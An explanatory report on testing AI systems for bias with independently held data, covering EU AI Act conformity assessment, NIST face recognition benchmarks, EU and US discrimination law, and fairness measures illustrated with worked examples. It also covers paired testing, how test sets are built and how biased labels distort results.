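# Testing AI systems for bias with independently held data: what government and conformity-body tests can detect

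## Who tests AI systems for bias, with whose data, and when

Bias testing means running an AI system on cases with known answers and comparing its errors across groups of people, such as women and men or younger and older adults. Developers usually do this themselves, with data they picked. Some governments, measurement institutes and certification bodies also test systems, using data that the developer did not choose and, ideally, has never seen. Data chosen and held by someone other than the developer are an independent test set, which many documents call a third-party validation dataset.

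The answer depends on the difference between bias and discrimination, two words that people often use interchangeably. Bias is a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or outputs. A tester can measure it with enough cases and a record of each person's group. Discrimination is a legal finding that a practice treated people worse, or put them at a disadvantage, on a protected ground such as ethnicity, sex, age or disability, without legal justification. A court or another competent authority makes that finding, and it weighs matters that no test set contains, such as the purpose of using the system.

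Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of high-risk systems, a class that includes much medical, hiring and policing software, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It treats bias as a possible cause of discrimination, distinct from discrimination itself. A test on independent data can find bias, and a court may accept the result as evidence, but whether the bias is unlawful depends on legal criteria that the test does not measure.

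### Three activities that share the name "third-party testing"

An outside body may simply read the developer's results. The developer picks the cases, runs the tests and writes the report, and the outside body checks whether the method is sound and whether the report gives separate figures for each group. This review can reveal a missing breakdown by group, but not a failure that the developer's tests never triggered.

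A more demanding check is to rerun the tests on the developer's data. This confirms that the figures are real and that they belong to the version on sale. But any gaps in the data remain. If the developer's test set includes forty women over seventy, the rerun tests the system on the same forty. And if some test cases also appeared in the training data, the system will do well on them both times.

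A bias test uses an independent test set only when an outside body runs the system on data it holds itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition this way. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs it keeps private. For its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST used four collections with 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Grother, who works on these tests at NIST, describes them as independent "black box" benchmarks, meaning that the testers run the software without looking inside it. He notes that they are not a certification.

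The usual argument for outside testing is that developers may go easy on themselves. *Independent Evaluations*, by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, makes this argument but also warns that pressure to publish internal evaluations may make companies less rigorous when they examine their own products. Independent data also address a problem that even honest developers have, which is that a test cannot reveal a weakness if none of its cases involve it.

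*Annex VII* to the EU's AI Act sets out what an outside assessor does before a high-risk system goes on sale, under rules that start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The assessor must examine the provider's technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as the task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. If the assessor is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. That duty does not specify whose data the assessor should use, so rerunning tests on the provider's own test set might well meet it.

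In practice, assessors are likely to review documentation more than they test systems. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of European bodies that certify medical devices, describes independent data sets as essential for any additional tests but reports that no easy pathway guarantees access to them. The paper also says that assessors will keep their focus on quality management systems and technical documentation, and that the Act does not require further testing by default. A medical AI system described as third-party assessed in Europe may therefore have undergone only a document review.

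The Commission proposed to remove access to the developer's data from the assessment of AI in medical devices and several other regulated products, but the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept it. BSI (2026), a certification company, had objected that bias and data gaps might go undetected without this access. BSI sells such assessments and has an interest in their scope, but an assessor does need access to a data set to check who is in it.

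### What "validation" means

The common name "third-party validation dataset" is confusing because people who build AI systems and people who approve them use "validation" to mean different things.

Machine-learning developers divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose settings and compare versions, and keep the test data for a final score. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act follows this usage, defining validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning its "non-learnable parameters", which are settings that the training process does not adjust. A validation set may be part of the training set. Validation data cannot give a fair final score, because the developer has already adjusted the system to do well on them.

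In medicine and product regulation, validation is the final check. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, adopts the definition then in US device rules: confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product can consistently meet the requirements for a specific intended use. Using the word for training and tuning conflicts with this definition, so FDA asks companies to avoid that use when they apply to sell a device.

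Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, distinguishes internal validation, which the developer performs, from external validation, which an independent party performs. It also separates technical validation, during development, from clinical validation, which takes place in a clinical setting once the model is complete. Clinical validation may use old records or follow new patients.

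The word "independent" can also mislead. The AI Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" before a system goes on sale, but the definition does not require an independent evaluator. Article 10 makes the provider responsible for both testing and training data. So data the developer held back can count as testing data under the Act without being an independent test set in the sense used here. Anyone who reads "independently validated" in a sales document should check who held the data and whether the developer used any of it while building the system.

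### The organisations involved

Under the AI Act, a company that develops software for finding tumours in scans and sells it to hospitals in the EU under its own name is the provider. A hospital that uses the software is a deployer.

A conformity assessment takes place before a product is sold and shows whether it meets the legal requirements. For some products, an outside organisation takes part. An organisation that tests, inspects or certifies products against set requirements is called a conformity assessment body. It becomes a notified body when an EU member state designates it to do this work under a particular EU law. BSI and the members of Team-NB are notified bodies.

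Many AI systems are never assessed by a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, which is part of the national system for supervising assessors, traces which procedure applies to which system. Providers of high-risk systems in education, employment and law enforcement, where discrimination is an obvious worry, follow an internal procedure that involves no notified body. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, Mittelstadt (2024) considers such self-assessment weaker oversight than outside assessment, and he wrote his guide for the organisations that may have to make up for that weakness.

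Equality bodies are public institutions, one or more in each country, with a mandate to counter discrimination. Under the AI Act, they can obtain documentation about a system through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale. If the documentation is not enough, Mittelstadt explains, they can ask the authority to have the system tested.

A national measurement institute such as NIST operates outside this chain. It develops measurement methods, publishes its results, and leaves buyers and regulators to act on them.

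Helsedirektoratet advises health organisations to test AI systems with representative data of their own, partly to detect bias before clinical use. The provider's CE mark indicates that a product conforms to EU law, but Helsedirektoratet warns that it does not necessarily mean the system will perform well on a particular hospital's patients, equipment and examination protocols. Records that the hospital selects and holds are a fully independent test set. But suppliers often help with these tests, and when they do, they usually process patient data on the hospital's behalf. The hospital then has to make sure that the supplier does not tune the system on the same records.

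### Before and after a system is in use

Ex-ante review means checking a system before anyone sells or uses it. For example, a company that wants to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States sends the FDA a marketing submission. The FDA's draft guidance recommends including evidence on whether the device benefits people of different race, ethnicity, sex and age similarly. The FDA reviews the submission before the device goes on sale, using test data that the company provides.

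A regulator, inspectorate, equality body or court carries out ex-post review once a system is in use. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid installed face recognition in its American stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how staff confronted customers, and in one case searched an eleven-year-old girl, because of bad matches. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. This evidence showed how the system performed in actual use, which a test before installation could only have approximated, but it came after customers had been harmed.

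The timing of a review and the source of its data are separate matters. A regulator can run an independent test before approval or years later, and it can also review a system at either stage without any data of its own.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

Most bias tests count two kinds of error. For example, an invented system scores benefit claims for signs of fraud and flags every claim that scores above a threshold of 70 out of 100. A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. To count either, the tester needs a reference label for each case, which is the answer that the test treats as correct. In this example, the label might come from an earlier human investigation. A test of the system on 1,650 claims gives the counts below.

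| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims in the test | 1,000 | 500 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 20 | 30 |
| Fraudulent claims in the test | 100 | 50 |
| Fraudulent claims missed (false negatives) | 30 | 15 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |

The false positive rate is the number of honest claims flagged in a group, divided by all honest claims in that group. An honest claimant in group B is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, although the raw counts of 20 and 30 are much closer. The false negative rate is the number of fraudulent claims missed, divided by all fraudulent claims, and it is the same for both groups. The system classifies 94% of claims correctly, but that figure alone doesn't show how its errors differ between the groups.

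Raising the threshold to 85 might reduce the number of honest claims flagged to 5 in group A and 10 in group B, but increase the number of fraudulent claims missed to 50 and 25. The false positive rates would fall to 0.5% and 2%, and both false negative rates would rise to 50%. The gap in false positive rates would narrow from 4 percentage points to 1.5, but group B's rate would go from three times group A's to four times. Someone could therefore report the change as an improvement by citing the gap, or as a worsening by citing the ratio. Bias results should be reported with the threshold used, and a test at a threshold that the deployer does not use may reveal little about how the system will treat the people it judges.

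Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a match. The software makes a false positive when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. To compare false positives, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches about 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall. NIST then reports the false positive rate at that threshold for each combination of age group, sex and region of birth.

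False negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the picture. Poor lighting can raise them for people with dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height can raise them for very tall or very short people. Differences in false positives appear even with good photographs, because an algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores within one group than within another. This can happen when the training data has too few images of the first group. A gap between groups in false negatives is therefore a reason to inspect the cameras as well as the algorithm, but better cameras may not reduce a gap in false positives.

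How much a false negative or a false positive matters depends on the use. As Grother explained when NIST published its 2019 study, when a phone fails to recognise its owner, a second attempt usually solves the problem. When software searches for one face among many, a false positive puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

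## Turning a ban on discrimination into something a test can measure

EU and US law each recognise two kinds of discrimination. One is treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity or sex, and the other is applying rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a disadvantage.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A lender discriminates directly if its software lowers the scores of applicants of a particular ethnic origin. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that EU law does not require intent, so the lender cannot defend itself by showing it meant no harm. Direct discrimination is lawful only where legislation expressly permits it, for example when a characteristic is a genuine requirement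 of a job.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the organisation using it can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Gerster*, a case about promotion in the Bavarian civil service, the employer credited some part-time workers with only two-thirds of their years of service. The rule did not mention sex, but 87% of the part-time workers were women. The EU's Court of Justice found the rule discriminatory unless the employer could justify it objectively.

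Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, expect most discrimination by automated systems to be indirect. The law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion, but a system can rely on correlated information, such as a postcode.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice applies to everyone but disproportionately excludes one group, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The law firm Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires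 lifting 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude more women than men, and is lawful only if business necessity justifies it.

The best-known threshold in this area is the four-fifths rule. If the share of one group that an employer selects is below 80% of the share for the group with the highest rate, the rule treats this as evidence of disparate impact. It comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has used since 1978. The EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb", and *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) criticises machine-learning researchers for giving it more weight than the law does.

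The guidelines may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. In its view, unequal effects should matter only as a way of uncovering intentional discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule withdrawing the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) that the opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts, and that workers can still sue. If courts adopted the Justice Department's reading, they would give less weight to a low selection rate and more to evidence that a system reacts to race or sex itself.

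### What a test set can show about each part of a claim

A discrimination claim must concern a ground that the law protects, so the test data must record each person's group in a way that matches the legal category. In *Jyske Finans*, a borrower challenged a requirement for extra identification that depended on country of birth. The Court of Justice ruled that country of birth does not by itself show that a person belongs to a given ethnic group. NIST's face recognition tests, which group people by region of birth, could face the same objection if a claimant used them as evidence of ethnic discrimination.

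Testers can measure outcomes for some groups that EU law does not clearly protect. Roy and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, note that EU law does not protect socio-economic status, although ten of the 27 member states have national laws that cover something like it. A test can also report separate figures for a combined group such as older women, but Meding considers it an open question whether the Court of Justice recognises discrimination that arises only from a combination of grounds.

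A court then compares the disadvantaged group with people in a similar situation, and the comparison has to cover the same population as the rule. The Court of Justice rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the rule applied throughout Germany. Independent test data may likewise be weak evidence if it is drawn from a whole country to test a system used on one employer's applicants, or from one hospital's records to test a product sold across the EU.

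Test data are most useful for showing a disadvantage, because they record how many people in each group the system refuses, flags or misidentifies. A test before deployment can also help, because the EU directives cover a rule that "would put" a group at a disadvantage, and the Court has sometimes accepted a hypothetical harm. But courts also weigh how serious the harm is, and a count of refusals does not show whether a person who is refused loses a discount or a home.

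In indirect discrimination, the rule or practice must cause the disadvantage. A test can show part of this causal link because the tester knows that the software produced every output, but it does not cover what staff do with the outputs afterwards. In direct discrimination, the claimant has to show that the protected characteristic itself led to the worse treatment. Comparing pairs of cases that differ only in that characteristic can sometimes show this, but comparing overall rates cannot.

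A test set cannot settle whether a disadvantage is justified. A tester might show that a hiring tool predicts job performance, or that a rival tool predicts it equally well while rejecting fewer women. Both findings are relevant to whether the employer needs the tool, but a court has to decide whether the employer's aim is legitimate and whether it outweighs the disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues think business considerations alone are unlikely to be enough to justify the disadvantage in the EU.

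### Four measures of bias

A hypothetical hiring system decides which applicants to approve. The reference label records whether each applicant is qualified. Approval is the positive result, so a false positive is an unqualified applicant whom the system approves, and a false negative is a qualified applicant whom it rejects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
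| Qualified applicants approved | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 50 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive value of an approval | 89% | 77% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the system approves. It is the most direct evidence of disadvantage in a claim of indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Group B's rate is 0.69 times group A's, so the system fails the four-fifths rule. Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity.

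An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in the false positive or false negative rate. This system has no such gap, because it approves 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. A gap would be evidence that the system treats equally qualified people differently depending on their group. Having no gap helps the employer argue that group B's lower selection rate reflects qualifications. That argument fails if the reference labels are wrong, for instance because they record whom biased managers hired in the past.

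Predictive value is the share of approved applicants who are qualified. In group A, 400 of the 450 approved applicants are qualified, or 89%, compared with 240 of 310, or 77%, in group B. Approval is therefore a less reliable sign that an applicant is qualified in group B than in group A.

Calibration applies the same idea to scores. A system is calibrated for both groups if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. It is not calibrated if, at a certain score, 70% of group A applicants are qualified but only 55% of group B applicants are. Predictive value and calibration mainly bear on justification. An employer who defends a tool as a good guide to who is qualified needs to show that this is true for both groups.

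### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The two groups in the example have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who are qualified: 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The selection rate depends on the base rate as well as on the system's errors:

selection rate = (share of qualified approved × base rate) + (share of unqualified approved × (1 − base rate))

For group A this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for group B it gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the selection rates match only if the base rates match or if the system approves qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless.

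Predictive value is the first term of that sum divided by the whole sum. Group B has fewer qualified applicants and more unqualified ones, so mistaken approvals make up a larger share of its approvals. The gap disappears if the system never approves an unqualified applicant, but few real systems are that accurate.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several such measures cannot all be equal when base rates differ, except under narrow conditions, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. Meding also credits Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a related result for calibrated scores in a 2016 paper.

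Because the measures conflict, improving one can worsen another. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, the system would have to approve 360 people in group B instead of 310. Suppose the employer lowers the threshold for that group alone, and 30 of the 50 additional people approved are qualified. The ratio of selection rates rises to 0.80, but the system then approves 90% of qualified applicants in group B compared with 80% in group A, and the predictive value in group B falls to 75%. Setting a threshold by group also makes the protected characteristic part of the decision, which could lead to a claim of direct discrimination or disparate treatment.

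Roy and Papadopoulos found a similar conflict in a widely used set of US census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Women in the data were about 0.36 times as likely as men to earn that much. A model built to identify high earners of both sexes equally well still gave women far fewer positive predictions. A second model, built to equalise selection rates, gave positive predictions to 26% of women and 28% of men, but partly by making more false positive errors for women.

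Perfect accuracy would not remove the disparity. In the invented example, a system that approved every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The ratio would be 0.60, which is worse than before. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that measures which accept existing inequalities as the baseline can give rise to a case of discrimination under EU law. They recommend measures that expose those inequalities, so that someone has to justify them. Equal error rates are therefore not a complete defence, especially if past discrimination helps explain why fewer people in group B are qualified.

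Whoever builds the test set also chooses its base rates. If the tester had included 500 qualified applicants from each group, the same system would have selected 45% of both and passed the four-fifths rule. A selection ratio means little unless the people in the test resemble the people who apply. For this reason, *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on invented profiles, is a screen to use before deployment, whereas a compliance audit calculates ratios from a deployer's real applicants, borrowers or patients. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools to include such ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Error rates are usually safer to report from a constructed test, because changing the number of qualified people in the test set does not in itself change them.

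### Paired cases

A tester can check whether a system relies on a protected characteristic by submitting the same case twice and changing only that characteristic. If a man's application scores 74 and an otherwise identical application from a woman scores 68, the difference in sex caused the lower score, provided the same application always gets the same score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends such comparisons because group rates describe whole populations and cannot explain individual decisions.

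In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a self-learning system to look for fraud. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes how the system treated nationality as a risk factor and gave higher risk scores to people who were not Dutch. Testing it with two files identical except for nationality would probably have exposed this. The legal meaning of that result would have been less clear, because the EU's Race Equality Directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. A claimant relying on the directive would also have had to connect nationality to ethnic origin.

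Paired cases can show that a system reacts to a characteristic, but not whether anyone intended it to. This matters less in the EU, where direct discrimination requires no intent, than in a US disparate treatment claim, where the result would be one piece of circumstantial evidence of intent.

A system can also pass a paired test and still discriminate indirectly. If it penalises career breaks, changing "Mr" to "Ms" on a CV will make no difference, but the system may refuse more women because more of them have taken breaks. Changing the career history as well would reveal the penalty, but the pair would no longer differ in sex alone. Changing names adds another difficulty, because a name that suggests an ethnic group may also suggest an age or a social class.

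The choice of comparison can also affect the result. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared nine CV variants with a reference version for five jobs. Depending on the variant, an average of 84% to 92% of candidates stayed on a ten-person shortlist. All nine variants passed the study's 80% limit, which was based on the four-fifths rule. The reference version scored 100% by definition because it was compared with itself, so some of the drop below 100% may come from rankings that shift after any change to a CV. A tester can check for this by changing an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and measuring how far the ranking moves.

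Comparing matched pairs can also catch bias that group rates miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Audit studies typically use matched applications.

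Courts may accept this evidence less readily than researchers do. Situation testing is the legal name for sending matched people or applications to see who gets worse treatment. Wachter and colleagues list it among the ways to show disadvantage in EU law, but they describe its admissibility as contested.

### The dispute over numerical limits

EU judges have mostly avoided fixed limits. Wachter and colleagues collected phrases the Court of Justice uses to describe an unlawful disparity, such as "considerably more" and "far more". Any figures vary with the case. The Court has found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected, and one of its advisers suggested that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller disparity may be enough if it persists for years.

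*Seymour-Smith* shows that a disparity can look small or large depending on whether a test compares the people who met a condition or those who did not. Under a British rule, employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court considered the difference too small to show indirect discrimination. The women's rate was 0.89 times the men's, which would also pass the four-fifths rule. But the two-year condition excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were about 38% more likely to lose the protection.

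Wachter and colleagues defend judges' freedom to decide by context. They argue that a developer who writes a limit into software takes over a decision that belongs to the courts. They also acknowledge that leaving everything open lets organisations choose whichever measure makes their system look best. Meding calls this "fairness hacking". The employer in the worked example could do it by publishing only the equal error rates.

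People who want fixed measures reasonably point out that a company cannot prepare for a test without knowing what counts as passing, and that an assessor needs a criterion for approving or rejecting a product. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) identifies what evidence would satisfy the AI Act's bias duties as a pressing open question. Roy and Papadopoulos propose their own measure for this purpose, with a set tolerance for differences between groups.

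But a fixed limit can distort behaviour. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) describes employers who, to avoid an investigation, dropped any assessment that failed the four-fifths rule, even if it measured ability objectively. An employer could also make the opposite mistake and treat a ratio of 0.81 as proof that a tool is lawful.

The AI Act does not resolve the dispute, because it doesn't define bias or set a limit for the biases providers must look for. European standards bodies are writing harmonised technical standards, and providers who follow them can be presumed to comply with the law. Mittelstadt expects these standards to cover how to measure bias but not which gaps are discriminatory. The plan for one of them refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which would leave much of the decision to the companies involved. Meding is more hopeful that standards will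 clarify the Act's requirements. Deman, in a student thesis, describes the Act as a product-safety law that regulates bias and leaves discrimination to existing equality law. On that reading, which fits the text of Article 10, a provider could comply with the Act and a deployer could still lose a discrimination case over the same system.

As a compromise, Wachter and colleagues propose standardising the evidence and leaving the verdict to judges. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people approved, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. In the worked example, group B makes up 56% of the applicants refused but only 41% of those approved. Among qualified applicants, it makes up 37.5% of both. The disparity disappears when qualifications are taken into account, so the legal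 question would be whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is justified. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained several models under constraints of this type and concluded that the models' legal fairness depended on the case and the justification.

This compromise seems the most workable for independent testing. Before running the system, a tester can choose and record the groups, the measures and a limit that triggers further investigation, which makes fairness hacking harder. The report should give the raw counts as well as the chosen measures. The first four rows of the table above are enough for a court or an equality body to calculate every measure discussed here except calibration, which also needs the scores.

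## Building a test set the developer has not seen

To produce those counts, a tester needs cases to run through the system, a record of each person's group, and a reference label for every case. An error in any of these can hide a gap between groups or create a false one. The tester also needs a legal basis for holding the data and a way to stop developers from learning the answers.

### Sources of cases

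Recruiting volunteers gives a tester the most control, because the tester decides how many people of each age, sex and ethnicity to invite. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a collection of about 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants, for checking whether AI systems work equally well across groups. A British test of police face recognition also used volunteers. Every additional person costs money, so these test sets tend to be small. Volunteers also select themselves, and may be healthier or more cooperative than the people the system will be used on. A tester cannot recruit volunteers for some cases, such as benefit fraud.

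Government archives hold data on far more people, at little cost per case, because an agency has already collected the data for another purpose. For its 2019 study, NIST used mugshots, visa photographs, and pictures from immigration benefit applications and border crossings. But an archive covers only the people an agency had a reason to record, so mugshots over-represent groups that the police arrest more often. A posed visa photograph is also usually clearer than a frame from a shop camera. The people in the archive did not volunteer for a test, and few testers outside government can get access to the data.

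Some clinical archives set aside some patients' data for testing. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a US archive that began with scans of COVID-19 patients, assigns about 80% of its patients to a public collection and 20% to a sequestered one, which it withholds. According to *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* (2023), the assignment method aims to balance the two collections by demographic group and other factors. All of a patient's scans go into the same collection. Such archives are expensive to build because someone has to remove identifying details, standardise the records and often pay doctors to label them.

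Balancing makes the withheld patients resemble the public ones, but not necessarily the country's patients. If few rural hospitals contribute scans, both parts will contain few rural patients. A developer who trains on the public part may do well on the withheld part because the scans come from the same hospitals and machines.

In clinical archives, the effect of belonging to a patient group can also be hard to separate from the effect of the equipment used. If a hospital with mostly older patients uses one make of slide scanner and a hospital with younger patients uses another, a system that performs worse on images from the first scanner will appear biased against older people. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) therefore advises that the mix of scanners should not depend on patients' age, although the mix of diagnoses may. It also recommends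 comparing the test set with the target population on each recorded feature, which requires good figures for that population.

Clues inside the images are harder to find. Testers can check for them by cutting the tumours out of the images and training a very simple model on what remains. If the model still predicts the diagnosis better than chance, something else in the images reveals it, and a system under test could use the same clue. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and Harrigian, 2025) presents a tool that searches for such clues automatically. It looks for attributes, such as the type of scanner, that help to predict the label and leave a detectable trace in the data. The tool can only examine attributes that someone recorded.

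Synthetic data, which software generates, avoid many of these problems. They are cheap to produce, and a tester can make as many cases as needed for a rare group. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a set of artificial brain scans with disease effects and biases that the researchers inserted themselves. Because they knew what they had inserted, they could measure how each bias affected a classifier and how well three remedies worked. But synthetic cases contain only the differences that their maker put in or that the software learned from real data, so they are useful for checking whether a test method can find a known bias but are much weaker evidence about real patients. They also do not always remove the need for sensitive data. Van Bekkum points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) that making representative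 synthetic data first requires a representative sample of real data.

A tester with access to an archive of photographs can fill its gaps by recruiting people from the missing groups. This works only if the tester also recruits some people from the other groups. Otherwise, a difference between the archive photographs and the new ones will look like a difference between groups.

### Recording who belongs to which group

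Asking people is the most direct method. Participants in Casual Conversations, for example, stated their own age and gender. Self-declaration suits characteristics that other people cannot see, such as religion or many disabilities. However, some people refuse to answer, and they may differ from those who answer.

An observer can assign groups instead, usually from a photograph. This makes sense when the suspected cause of bias is visible, such as skin tone. In Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of pictures of skin conditions, annotators judged each person's skin type from the image. Such classifications are less reliable when the lighting is poor or annotators disagree. Skin type is not the same as ethnicity, so a gap in results between light and dark skin is indirect evidence of ethnic discrimination.

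When neither method is possible, testers infer a person's group from a proxy, such as a name or a postcode. Van Bekkum describes a fictional Dutch agency, based on a real one, that looks for fraud in student grants. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode would probably mislead the agency, because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students who receive grants. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures the strength of proxies by training a model to predict the protected characteristic from the other data. A tester could use the same method on people whose group is known to find how often the proxy is wrong.

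A national statistics office can sometimes link a list of people to official registers and return only totals for each group, so the tester never sees anyone's ethnicity. Auditors of a Dutch agency arranged this. But registers often record where people or their parents were born, which is not the same as ethnicity, and they miss people who never registered.

Mistakes in these records usually make a gap look smaller. In an invented test of honest benefit claimants, a system wrongly flags 2% of the 9,000 people in group A and 6% of the 1,000 in group B. The table shows what happens if the tester records 10% of each group as belonging to the other.

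| | Correct records | 10% of each group misrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded in group A | 9,000 | 8,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 168 |
| False positive rate, group A | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| People recorded in group B | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate, group B | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Gap | 4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

A 10% error rate halves the gap because group A is so much larger. The 900 people from group A who enter group B's figures equal the 900 members of group B who remain there. In general:

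measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of recorded A who belong to B − share of recorded B who belong to A)

In this example, the calculation is 4 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.50), or about 2. A tester can estimate the two shares by asking a sample of people for their real group, then use the formula in reverse to correct the result.

The formula assumes that mistakes in recording people's group are unrelated to the system's mistakes. If a tester infers ethnicity from names, and the system treats people with distinctive names worst, the tester will identify the people most affected and miss others in the same group. The measured gap could then be larger than the true one.

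### When the reference labels are biased

A reference label often records a person's past decision, so a system that repeats that person's prejudice will appear accurate. Suppose 100 capable women and 100 capable men applied for a job, and managers hired 70 of the women and all of the men. A system that copies these decisions makes no errors for either sex when the tester uses them as labels. If the tester instead labels applicants by whether they were capable, the system wrongly rejects 30% of the women and none of the men.

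The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science*, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated that cost as a measure of need. It did not use race.

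Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm looked fair when tested against cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But testing it against illness showed that, at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

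They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The algorithm's maker, Optum, confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked Optum's parent company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools.

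*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests that wrong labels deserve more attention than they usually get. The researchers took seven data sets and removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. They also changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, and varied how strongly other features acted as proxies for group membership. Removing people did less harm than the research literature usually suggests, while wrong labels combined with strong proxies could do much more.

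They could see this because they added no errors to the test data. If they had changed the test labels in the same way, a model that copied the errors would have scored well. The test data could still have contained errors from before the experiment. One of the data sets covers reoffending, and the researchers note that crime data reflect where the police make arrests.

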